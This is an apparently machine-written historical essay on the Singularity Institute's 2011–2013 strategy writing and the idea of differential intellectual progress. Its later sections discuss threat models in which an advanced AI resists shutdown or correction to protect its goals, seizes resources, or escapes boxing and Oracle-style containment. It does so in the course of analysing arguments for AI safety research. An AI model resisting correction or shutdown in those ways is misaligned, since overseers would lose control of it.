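# Differential intellectual progress: the Singularity Institute's strategy writing, 2011–2013

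## The Singularity Institute and its strategy papers, 2011–2013

Differential intellectual progress is the proposal that people should advance work that lowers a risk before work that raises it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this proposal in a book chapter on artificial intelligence while both worked for the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit. They distinguished capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, whatever goals they serve, from safety research, which aims at advanced AI that acts as its makers intend and causes no catastrophe. They wanted safety research to finish before capability research.

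Between 2011 and 2013 the Institute's staff also tried to work out what this meant for an organisation with a handful of researchers and little money. They considered whether to do mathematics, write surveys, train people to think better, or raise funds. Their answers changed over time and are spread across a strategic plan, an online book, a few essays and two series of blog posts.

### The Institute in 2011

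Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to its *Strategic Plan* (2011). By 2011 its work went well beyond research. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people to hear scientists and businesspeople talk about future technology. Staff also ran courses in rationality, by which they meant methods of clear thinking taken from cognitive science, probability theory and decision theory. The Institute cultivated LessWrong, a discussion site on the same subjects with more than 100,000 visitors a month. Much of the strategy writing later appeared there.

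In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute and asked them to list everything they were doing. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas published in academic venues, partly for prestige. Two more researchers were preparing work for a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research literatures, such as the one on nutrition, a project with no direct connection to AI.

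All this cost around $500,000 a year. Over the previous year the Institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had also become a donor. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 and Salamon $36,000. These are rough figures from a conversation. On a budget this small, adding a single salary was a serious decision, which helps to explain why the staff wrote so much about priorities.

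Muehlhauser does not appear in Karnofsky's notes because he had not yet joined the Institute. He started as an intern in April 2011, as he recalled in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, and was Executive Director by December. He contributed to every strategy text covered here. The "Institute's view" of these years is therefore largely his account of it, and colleagues may have weighed some matters differently.

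In early 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and narrowed its work. The new name is on the title page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of arguments about how fast AI might advance. "The Institute" here means the organisation under both names.

### Intelligence explosion, Friendly AI, whole brain emulation

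The strategy texts lean on a few terms that the Institute's regular readers already knew.

The mathematician I. J. Good coined "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) described it as a chain of events in which AI of roughly human ability leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The mechanism is feedback, since designing AI is an intellectual task and a machine that surpassed people at it could design an even better machine, which could do the same.

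Friendly AI was the Institute's name for a self-improving AI whose goals are stable and good for humanity. Stability is a separate problem because such a system would have to hold on to the same overall goal while it kept rewriting its own source code. An AI could be unfriendly in the Institute's sense without being hostile. *So You Want to Save the World* (Muehlhauser 2011) quotes a summary by the researcher Daniel Dewey, who said that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI is unlikely to share them unless somebody makes a considerable effort to build them in.

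Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it thinks as that brain did. Muehlhauser saw a possible use for it, because emulated people could think through what humans value faster than biological people can, and with a better view of their own minds. He also saw a danger that engineers working toward a faithful copy might learn enough about brains to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's mechanisms without reproducing any person's values.

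### The strategic plan of August 2011

Karnofsky told the Institute in February that he accepted several of its most controversial premises, including the claim that unfriendly AI could threaten human existence, but that he doubted its team. He saw few achievements that would impress outsiders, and he thought most of the people best placed to judge the Institute's arguments seemed to be ignoring them. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider and said they were working to prove themselves.

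The plan followed six months later. The LessWrong announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), gave most of the credit to Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm and described the release as part of an effort to be more transparent. The plan persuaded at least one commenter to donate another $500. The commenter had been disappointed by the GiveWell interviews and had not been considering a gift in that round.

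The Singularity Institute gave its mission as to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". Three core strategies served that mission:

1. Solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and other relevant fields. The steps included stating the problems clearly, recruiting people who could solve them (from mathematics olympiads, for example) and estimating current levels of AI risk.
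2. Mobilise people and other resources. Here the Institute put the Summit, LessWrong, volunteers, grant applications, academic publications for a wider readership, and better relations with donors.
3. Improve the organisation itself. The items ran from audited accounts and a whistleblower policy to lines of credit, so that the Institute could make payroll when cash ran short.

For 2011–2012 the Institute named four top priorities: public-facing research; outreach, education and fundraising; organisational effectiveness; and the Summit. It expected published research to advance its mission and also raise its credibility, which would bring in money and able collaborators. The Institute planned to move rationality training to a separate organisation so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI. When readers of the announcement asked why it was keeping the Summit, a staff member answered that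 the Summit might also move at some point, but that moving the training was more urgent.

The plan ended with two budgets. If income held steady, Yudkowsky would finish his books and return to Friendly AI research, and the Institute would invite four to eight more research associates. An extra $500,000 would pay for two more full-time researchers, a two-week summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers, and large prizes for solving important problems. By the estimate given to Karnofsky, that sum would have roughly doubled the Institute's annual spending.

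The plan covers only what one organisation should do with its staff and its next half million dollars. A theory of differential progress would also need a reason why some kinds of knowledge should arrive before others and a way to tell the two kinds apart, and the plan contains neither. The closest items are two research tasks under the first strategy, estimating the prospects for AGI and modelling the pathways to an intelligence explosion. Their results would at best be raw material for such a theory. The plan also does not mention that research on Friendly AI could help somebody else build a dangerous system.

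The omission is odd, because the staff already had that worry. When Karnofsky named patents and commercially viable inventions among the achievements he would find impressive, they answered that their mission was to get Friendly AI built before the unfriendly kind, and that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could work directly against it. Karnofsky thought a group with real insight into AGI should be able to produce something in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation, and that the gains in money and reputation would probably outweigh the risk. The staff disagreed but allowed that they might change their minds. The idea that the order of discoveries matters was therefore already guiding decisions at the Institute in early 2011, though it had no name in the Institute's public documents and no worked-out argument behind it. Perhaps the plan omitted it simply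 because donors were asking about accounts and governance.

### The texts and their dates

The idea became public over the following months. *So You Want to Save the World* was on LessWrong by December 28, 2011, when a reader posted it to Hacker News. Muehlhauser advised most people to donate. The rest of the essay gave capable researchers a long list of open problems in three categories: safe AI architectures, safe AI goals, and strategy. Under strategy, he asked which technologies people should speed up and which they should slow down, using an older term from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, "differential technological development". He admitted he did not know whether researchers should start with the theory of controlling AI or with strategic questions, or even whether research was more urgent than building up a community and its funding.

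For readers who wanted something easier, Muehlhauser pointed to *Facing the Singularity*, an online book he was still writing, later titled *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. It contains a compact definition of differential intellectual progress that later writers have quoted. For instance, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* credits the proposal to Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter but takes the definition from the online book.

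The chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" began as the extended abstract of January 2011 by Salamon and Bostrom, who promised to set out the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, the evidence for them, and why the matter was important. By the time of the full draft, the authors were Muehlhauser and Salamon. Muehlhauser invited comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* while the chapter was under peer review. One commenter, who had never read an article about AI, found the discussion of Friendly AI compelling and frightening but thought the opening disclaimers made the authors sound defensive.

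Muehlhauser, who co-wrote the chapter, was modest about what it would contribute. In December 2011 a LessWrong reader complained that the Institute talked endlessly about important problems but showed little progress on them. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), agreed that the Institute had to publish more. He explained that progress was hard when nobody had yet clearly summarised even the basics, so he was writing "platform" papers first. He named four such works, including the chapter, and granted that only one, a planned list of open problems in Friendly AI, might count as significant research. By his account, then, the chapter that proposed differential intellectual progress was mainly a survey. It defines the idea and argues for it briefly, so readers who want the full reasoning also need the other texts.

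Two LessWrong series by Muehlhauser followed in 2012. "AI Risk and Opportunity" attempted a systematic analysis of strategy, and "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction" described particular projects that money could fund. One instalment of the latter proposed the list of open problems. In it, Muehlhauser admitted that the Institute had not yet explained much of its technical research agenda and argued that it should keep much of that agenda secret. The last text in the group, "MIRI's Strategy for 2013", announced the renamed organisation's priorities.

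| Text | Date | Author | Audience | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Plan* | August 2011 | The Institute; chiefly Helm and Muehlhauser | Donors and supporters | Set goals for the organisation |
| *So You Want to Save the World* | By December 28, 2011 | Muehlhauser | Capable researchers | List the open problems |
| *Facing the Singularity* | In progress by December 2011 | Muehlhauser | General readers | Explain the case for concern in simple terms |
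| "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" | Preprint by March 31, 2012; book April 2013 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Academics and newcomers | Survey the evidence and its consequences |
| "AI Risk and Opportunity" | 2012 | Muehlhauser | LessWrong readers | Analyse strategy |
| "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction" | 2012 | Muehlhauser | Potential funders | Propose projects |
| "MIRI's Strategy for 2013" | 2013 | Muehlhauser | Supporters | Announce the new focus |

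Some writers date Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter to 2012 and others to 2013. Springer published it in Eden, Moor, Søraker and colleagues (2012), *Singularity Hypotheses*, which has a 2012 copyright line but came out as an e-book on April 3, 2013 and in hardcover ten days later. The chapter's first page gives the authors' employer as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name from early 2013, next to the 2012 copyright and an email address at singularity.org.

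Several of the surviving copies are also later versions than their dates suggest. *So You Want to Save the World* now has a note describing it as "very out-of-date" and directing readers to MIRI's research page. A reader's request for a list of changes shows that Muehlhauser was already revising it soon after publication. The link to the chapter's draft has led to the preprint since March 2012. Such copies are good evidence of what the Institute thought in these years, but they don't reliably show the month in which a particular phrase first appeared.

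## What differential intellectual progress means

### From technology to intellectual progress

The idea grew out of an older, narrower one. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, examined scenarios of human extinction and recommended a policy he called differential technological development. He defined it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", and he cared most about beneficial technologies that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

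Bostrom thought that nobody could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast different technologies developed and perhaps the order in which they arrived. Convergence Analysis, a research group that later compared the various terms, quotes his reasons at length.

Muehlhauser and Salamon quoted Bostrom's recommendation with approval and extended it. They wrote that a good outcome from an intelligence explosion also depends on solving certain problems in decision theory (how an agent should choose) and value theory (what is worth wanting) before anyone creates the first AI. The solutions would be arguments and theorems, which few people would call technologies. A proof that an AI could rewrite its own decision procedure without losing its goals might matter a great deal for safety, but a funder who read Bostrom's recommendation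 strictly would have no reason to pay for it.

They therefore proposed differential intellectual progress, which includes Bostrom's policy as a special case. They define it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, they want progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety to "outpace our progress on the problems of AI capability", so that "we develop safe superhuman AIs before we develop (arbitrary) superhuman AIs". "Arbitrary" means of any kind, safe or not.

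Muehlhauser gives the same definition in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of his online book. He also counts strategic research as intellectual progress, including research on which technologies funders should move money toward or away from. He lists donating to research groups and persuading influential people separately, as actions to be guided by such research. The term therefore covers learning about a risk but excludes many of the actions people might take in response.

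### When the term appeared

In his December 2011 list of open problems, Muehlhauser still used only Bostrom's term, although many of the problems belonged to decision theory and value theory. An early version of the chapter's opening, which he posted on LessWrong as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, doesn't contain the new phrase either. But that excerpt stops well before the recommendations, so the phrase could have been in the rest of the draft.

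The term had certainly appeared by the time readers were commenting on the chapter's complete text. In the comments on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, one reader quoted the passage on AI as one of the chapter's main recommendations. An early wiki entry on the term credits the same words to Muehlhauser's online book. Both quotations put "philosophical" before "scientific" and have no brackets around "arbitrary", whereas later copies of the chapter and the book reverse the adjectives and add the brackets. Muehlhauser evidently used one passage in both places and revised it in both. The term most likely dates from the winter of 2011–2012, but the surviving copies do not show whether it appeared first in the chapter or the book.

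### Effort, speed and order of arrival

Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition combines three separable ideas. "Prioritizing" is advice about effort for anyone who assigns money or researchers. "Outpace" compares two rates of progress. "Before" refers to the order in which safe and unsafe machines arrive.

In an invented example, safety research needs 60 units of work and advances by 2 units a year, so it takes 30 years. Capability research needs 100 units and advances by 4 a year, so it takes 25. Superhuman AI therefore becomes possible five years before anyone knows how to make it safe. The table shows this case and four variations.

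| Invented case | Safety, units a year | Capability, units a year | Safety finishes | Capability finishes | Which is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 30 years | 25 years | Capability |
| Slightly more safety work | 2.2 | 4 | 27.3 years | 25 years | Capability |
| More safety work still | 2.5 | 4 | 24 years | 25 years | Safety |
| Both speeds up by half | 3 | 6 | 20 years | 16.7 years | Capability |
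| Slower capability work | 2 | 3 | 30 years | 33.3 years | Safety |

A donor who raises safety research from 2 units a year to 2.2 improves the allocation of effort, but safety research still finishes more than two years late. It has to exceed 2.4 units a year to finish first, because at exactly 2.4 its 60 units would take the full 25 years. The required rate rises if the increase comes later. After twenty years at 2 units a year, safety research would have 20 units and five years left, so it would need to exceed 4 units a year.

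At 2.5 units a year, safety research finishes first because it has less work to do, even though capability research still completes more units per year. If safety research had needed 200 units, it would have finished fifteen years after capability research, even at 5 units a year against 4. Safety research that "outpaces" capability research is therefore guaranteed to finish first only if "outpace" means completing a larger share of its own remaining work each year than capability research does, and only if it keeps doing so. Nobody knew in 2012 how much work remained on either side, so nobody could say what speed would be enough.

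If safety research is on course to finish after AI is developed, making both kinds of work 50% faster brings both dates forward but still leaves safety late. Anything that helps researchers in general, such as better education or faster economic growth, might have this effect. An improvement to science as a whole is differential progress only if it favours safety.

Slowing capability research to 3 units a year reverses the order without any additional safety work. The definition therefore permits slowing, whether or not anyone could actually slow AI research. Bostrom had explicitly included it, and Convergence Analysis also counts slowing a risk-increasing development as differential progress. One reader of the Convergence post objected that a slowdown is hardly progress. The post's writer agreed about the wording and would have preferred "development", which doesn't imply improvement.

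The example makes the threshold look sharper than it would be in practice. If safety research needed 52 units instead of 60, the small increase to 2.2 would be decisive, cutting the time to finish from 26 years to 23.6. Someone who doesn't know the true figure can reasonably assume that a modest contribution modestly raises the chance of the right order. An organisation that spent half a million dollars a year could hardly hope to do more.

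Muehlhauser seems to have cared most about the order in which safety and capability research succeed. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, he describes the two as competitors in a race, admits that this oversimplifies, and judges that capability research is ahead and extending its lead. He writes that the first superhuman AI has to be safe because humanity may not get a second chance. On this reading, effort and speed are means to getting the order right.

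Reading differential intellectual progress as a concern with order helps a donor choose between two safety projects, which advice to put safety before capability does not. It directs money to whatever part of the safety problem is most likely to be unfinished when superhuman AI becomes possible. The gap might be a neglected piece of mathematics or a shortage of people able to do it.

Finishing safety research first would not guarantee that the first superhuman AI is safe. The wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, points out that a Friendly AI requires both AGI and a theory of Friendliness, while AGI work alone could produce an unfriendly AI. In the invented example, safety research finishes in year 24, but no superhuman AI can be built until year 25. Both safe and unsafe designs are possible then, so the builders still have to choose a safe one.

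### Tomasik's positive-sum argument

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, used the term in his October 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He quoted the definition but left out the clause about order, and said he would replace "risk" with "suffering". He was interested in a broader comparison between the growth of technology and the growth of what he called wisdom: philosophical sophistication, tolerance, and institutions that help people cooperate.

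Tomasik argued that people with very different values should all want this kind of progress. In an arms race, each team is under pressure to build an AI that can win, even if the result is much worse than the team would ideally want and ignores everyone else's wishes. With more time, the parties could compromise on how to shape AI, and each could expect a better result by its own standards. Tomasik himself worried that hurried developers would be less likely to prevent suffering inside the AI's computations, for example in simulations of sentient beings.

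The benefit depends on who slows down. Tomasik thought that if cautious people paused to reflect while the most aggressive developers carried on, the cautious people would be less likely to win. He also considered a case where the United States slowed its technology and China did not. He guessed that the harm from China gaining influence would be small compared with the benefit of slower technology worldwide, partly because most non-military technology spreads across borders.

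He also found cases in which greater wisdom would leave someone worse off. In one case, a Stone Age tribe wants to preserve the Earth untouched and another wants to develop it. If both remain ignorant, the Earth stays undeveloped, so educating both tribes can hurt the preservationists. Tomasik replied that wiser tribes might also negotiate and agree on modest development with protection for nature, while ignorant tribes might go to war.

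In Tomasik's second case, which is harder to answer, work on disaster shelters depends on the number of supporters minus the number of opponents, and ten people support shelters while one opposes them. If education multiplies both groups by a hundred, their proportions stay the same but the margin rises from 9 to 900. Tomasik thought he would probably be an opponent, because shelters make humanity more likely to colonise space but don't make its values more humane. In that case, more education would work against his aims. The positive-sum claim therefore also assumes that most of what educated people go on to do is good by everyone's standards. Tomasik acknowledged that he was assuming this and hoped that exceptions were few.

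The essay also discusses economic growth, which advances both technology and wisdom. If AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, the question is whether people will be wiser at that point if growth has been fast or slow. Showing that growth makes people more tolerant doesn't answer it. Tomasik leaned toward slow growth, arguing that medieval people who had raced to the edge of building AI would have lacked centuries of moral and political learning. But he did not consider the matter settled. Carl Shulman had raised with him the possibility that slower growth might provoke wars, which might accelerate military AI.

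Tomasik was more confident that faster computer hardware would be harmful. In a later update, he gave reasons drawn from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Better hardware could bring AI sooner, let more groups join an arms race, and favour brute-force designs that people find hard to understand. It could also create an "overhang", a stock of computing power that nobody yet knows how to use fully, so that one software breakthrough would produce a sudden jump in ability. Several of these effects do more than bring AI sooner. In the invented example, faster hardware might bring the capability date forward and also increase the safety work needed.

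Both men were sceptical of the common argument that people should develop risky technology early, while it is still weak, so that society starts to take the danger seriously. Tomasik objected that this reasoning can justify any speed, since one could argue either that slowing down gives people time to reflect or that speeding up alarms them while the danger is still manageable.

In the essay, Tomasik suggested promoting liberal-arts education, more cosmopolitan attitudes and the growth of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. But he guessed that direct AI work like the Institute's was worth more per dollar, though not vastly more.

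### Later uses

People who knew Muehlhauser's work took some time to settle on a definition. Early versions of the Alignment Forum entry defined differential intellectual progress as a "situation" in which risk-reducing development of AGI takes precedence over risk-increasing development. This limited the idea to AI and presented a recommendation as a state of affairs. An editor later substituted Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, explaining in the edit log that the concept was not only about AGI. Another edit highlighted the connection with Bostrom's older term.

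Convergence Analysis treated differential technological development as part of differential intellectual progress, which it placed within the broader category of "differential progress". This category also includes changes that need no new ideas. Someone had to invent democracy, for instance, but its spread to another country may depend mainly on political activity. According to the Convergence post, much of Tomasik's essay is about differential progress in this sense. Readers still found the boundary unclear, since introducing democracy to a country involves plenty of thinking about constituencies and parliaments.

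The Convergence post also distinguishes differential progress from doing good in general. Buying bednets to prevent infant deaths may be an excellent use of money without changing the risks humanity faces. Delaying a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives could count as differential progress and still be a mistake. Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition doesn't measure overall good either, because it sorts knowledge only by its effect on risk.

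Bostrom kept his own term but came to use "technology" much more loosely. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, his later publications count institutional designs, ideologies and concepts as technologies. In this sense, differential technological development is roughly as broad as differential progress and no longer leaves the gap that Muehlhauser and Salamon set out to fill. A writer who uses Bostrom's phrase today may therefore mean either the narrowest or the widest of the three concepts.

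Others have also taken up the comparison of speeds. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, has worried that AI will accelerate technology more than philosophy and moral understanding. He was less worried about technologies that make people smarter, because those would probably help all kinds of thinking about equally. More recent writers have looked for ways to make AI favour wisdom. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* page collects posts on automating philosophy, on AI for forecasting and on "artificial wisdom".

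Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks how a civilisation can supply enough safety as its technology grows more powerful, and he uses an example from outside AI to show why the order of inventions matters. The danger from long-range missiles depends partly on whether an effective missile shield comes before or after many countries deploy them. He also describes a case in which a better order would not help. There may be a cheap and easy means of mass destruction, perhaps a self-replicating nanomachine, against which no defence works. Accelerating protective technology would then achieve nothing, and the only protection would be to keep people from developing the dangerous knowledge.

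## The argument that safety research must finish first

The order of discoveries matters only if somebody is likely to build a dangerous AI and other people can still do something about it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence for three claims: that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving this century, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that the result could destroy everything people value or benefit them enormously, depending on whether anyone controlled it. Their advice to put safety first needs some further steps, which come from later in the chapter and from Muehlhauser's online book. In full, the argument has six premises:

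1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, an intelligence explosion will probably follow.
3. Most goals that the resulting AI could have would lead it to do harm, because human values are hard to specify and many different goals call for the same dangerous means.
4. If the first such AI has the wrong goals, humanity may get no second chance.
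5. Confining the AI, or building one that only answers questions, would delay the danger without ending it.
6. Capability research is ahead of safety research, and extra effort on safety could change which finishes first.

### Human-level AI before 2100

An obvious reply to the first premise in 2012 was that AI researchers had been trying since a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and no machine yet had abilities as broad as a person's. Muehlhauser and Salamon used a deliberately crude model to consider how much this long wait should count. Suppose somebody tosses a weighted coin every year, and human-level AI arrives the first time the coin lands on "AI". If the yearly chance is p, the probability of 56 years without AI is (1 − p)⁵⁶.

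If the yearly chance of developing AI were 10%, the chance of 56 years passing without it would be 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%, so anyone who started with an estimate that high should largely abandon it. With a yearly chance of 1%, the figure is 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%, so a 56-year wait is unsurprising. The record is therefore strong evidence against AI being due any year now, but very weak evidence against its arriving within the century.

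But the same record also fits much lower chances. The table adds a coin with a 0.1% yearly chance and extends the calculation to cover 2013 to 2099.

| Yearly chance of AI | Probability of 56 years without it | Chance of AI from 2013 to 2099 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 8% |

Someone who at first found the three coins equally plausible would give them weights of about 0.2%, 37.5% and 62.3% after the 56 years, which implies a 27% chance of human-level AI before 2100. Someone who had favoured the 0.1% coin from the start would end up closer to 8%. Fifty-six years without success is fairly likely with either of the lower coins, so it can't show which estimate is right. The model therefore answers one objection to the premise, but the word "substantial" needs other support.

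The model also holds the yearly chance constant, although AI research was gaining more people and faster computers over time. Anyone estimating the date today would look at what AI systems can do rather than how long people have waited for them.

This premise was among the less contested ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on May 11, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the Institute. He mentioned doubts about whether AGI was close enough to matter and whether it would be as powerful as the staff supposed, but wrote that if those were the only objections, he would find the case strong enough to justify investment. He considered three other objections more serious.

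### From human-level AI to an intelligence explosion

The second premise rests on differences between software and brains. Engineers can copy a program in minutes, run it on more hardware and edit it. Copies of a human-level AI that worked on AI design could therefore soon form a large research staff, which would strengthen the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. Salamon and Bostrom's 2011 abstract opens with precedents for radical speed-ups to make another seem less outlandish.

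Feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first AI takes twelve months to design a better one. If each generation needs half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into two years. But the easy improvements may run out faster than the designers improve. If each generation needs 10% longer than the last, only seven will fit into ten years. Karnofsky noted that the idea of a self-improving algorithm sounded very powerful but had so far not led to many "explosions" in software. He also expected the relevant kind of self-improvement to come with strong AGI or after it, by which time people would already have a very useful machine to consult.

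Robin Hanson, an economist who had debated Yudkowsky on this subject, doubted that an intelligence explosion would be local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) called him one of the most informed critics of that idea and quoted his description of it. In that description, a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to a single system, which then improves rapidly. A person can doubt this story and still expect very fast change. Hanson thought that growth had accelerated in a few great jumps, from primates to humans to farmers to industry. But if the next jump spread across the whole economy, no single AI would necessarily end up in charge.

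Stronger versions of the premise need more evidence. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, describes a "singularity hypothesis" in which self-improving agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a more modest assumption, that AI becomes able to accelerate research, and argues that this could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Many AI systems in many laboratories could produce that result together. The worry in this case is that people would face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, resources in space and the moral status of digital beings.

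AI that does research could also do safety research, so automation alone doesn't show which side will finish first. In the invented example from earlier, safety research completes 2 of its 60 units a year and capability research completes 4 of its 100. After twenty years, each has 20 units left. If AI then makes both ten times as fast, capability research finishes in six months and safety research in a year. Safety research is then six months late instead of five years, but the time left to prepare has also fallen from five years to six months. For safety research to finish first, AI would have to speed it up more than twice as much as capability research. Evidence that AI is accelerating research in general therefore supports the second premise but doesn't show which side will finish first. A study that compared the two speed-ups would be more useful to someone deciding what to fund.

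Muehlhauser did not think the case for safety research depended on an intelligence explosion. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, he argued that machines would eventually perform most tasks, that they would not necessarily do things people like, and that research done now could improve the odds. He added that a hardware overhang could make the transition sudden even without self-improvement, since the world could go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as people could copy files.

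### Why most goals would lead to harm

Muehlhauser and Salamon expected an advanced AI to be better than people at manufacturing, science, persuasion and strategy, so people would have nothing to offer it in a negotiation. It might then destroy what people value as a side effect of pursuing something else. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems would still benefit from more computers and electricity, and it would prove fewer theorems if somebody switched it off. The same is true of many other goals, so they thought the danger did not depend on the AI's exact goal.

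Giving the AI goals that people would endorse could avoid this, but the paper describes two obstacles. First, some designs might have no clear place to put a goal, such as AI that borrows its tangled code from the human brain, or AI that engineers produce by simulated evolution without understanding the result. Second, even with a transparent design that has an explicit "utility function" to score possible outcomes, somebody would still have to write down what humans value.

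Springer printed a short commentary by Hanson after the chapter, which a LessWrong user later posted in full as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. Hanson thought that Muehlhauser and Salamon had mistaken an old problem for a new one. Human power has grown faster and faster over the long term, and values have changed faster too. People therefore share more and more of their lives with younger generations who have different values and more power. Hanson substituted "descendants" for "machines" in the chapter's passage about machines that people could not negotiate with. He thought the passage worked equally well, since it hardly matters whether one's powerful successors are machines or humans.

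Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. Hanson called people who want more than that "value totalitarians", by analogy with political totalitarians who sacrifice economic growth to keep control. On his reading, Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to hold back the growth of its abilities until they could be sure of controlling the values of whatever came next. He doubted that this was feasible, because transparent AI would have to be among the earliest and most efficient kinds, and then either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others. Even if it was feasible, he was wary of the concentration of power it required. He still thought the approach deserved to be among the options.

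The post includes no reply from Muehlhauser and Salamon, but the user who posted the commentary wrote a quick one on their behalf, warning that theirs would look very different. The user argued that calling a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design a "child" does not mean we owe it what we owe children, so Hanson needs a reason to think AI resembles descendants in the ways that matter. The user also argued that the charge of brainwashing applies in both directions, because a developer who picks a design that ends up hostile to humans has determined its values just as much as one who picks a friendly design. Another reader added that earlier generations differed over things like religion, and few children have had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their parents, whereas an AI might want to convert the Earth and its inhabitants into computing hardware.

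These replies answer the analogy well. If an AI's values could be that alien, Hanson's long history of generational conflict offers little comfort, and whether they would be that alien is a factual question about AI. But the replies mostly don't address his worry about power. Muehlhauser and Salamon hoped that a Friendly AI with a sufficient lead could permanently prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. A machine able to do that would have something close to the global control that alarmed Hanson, whatever its values.

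Karnofsky had a more practical doubt about the third premise. He observed that programmers can often judge a system's intelligence only by asking whether it does what they want. The makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, checked its answers against those of a well-informed person, and the makers of the phone assistant Siri checked whether it was helpful. Friendliness might therefore be built into any successful AGI. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical. His observation is a reason to expect AI to perform well in tests. But a system can pass every test its makers think of and still behave badly in a situation they never tried, and the Institute was worried about what a much more powerful AI would do after testing.

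### A single attempt

The fourth premise follows from the two before it. An AI far more capable than people, with a reason to protect its goals, would resist any attempt to correct it. If it succeeded, its makers could not learn from the mistake and try again. A more gradual transition would weaken the premise, because early systems could fail visibly while people still had the power to fix those systems.

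Karnofsky agreed that having only one attempt was dangerous, but he argued that this counted against the Institute's approach. He imagined that the staff had built a vastly superhuman AI with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome at more than 90%. The proof might contain an error, or its mathematical definition of safety might be wrong. The programmers might have given the AI exactly the values they intended, only to find that those values were catastrophic. Or the AI might have the right goals but a flawed model of the world. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers have had decades to refine their proofs of security and still find mistakes in them. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without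 feedback, and that the Institute would be making "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without a single experiment.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He wanted to prove that an AI would keep its goals while it modified itself, because he thought it had no chance of working without such a proof. He considered choosing the right thing to prove to be most of the difficulty. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but the brain that holds them is finite, and so is the number of traps. He wrote that he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome given two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses.

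That last remark is a large concession, because under the fourth premise wrong guesses carry a penalty, and under the first there may be much less than two hundred years. Muehlhauser, more directly, agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and listed further ways it could go wrong, but said that failing to try was worse. His answer works only if the alternative to a Friendly AI is an unfriendly one, and Karnofsky thought there was a third possibility.

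### Boxes, oracles and tools

In the chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon considered several ways to make AI safe without solving the problem of its goals. Developers might restrict its access to the outside world or build an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI" that would watch over humanity for a while. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought an Oracle would have dangers of its own. Even if a team built a safe Oracle or a secure box, other teams would probably be close behind, and some would be less careful.

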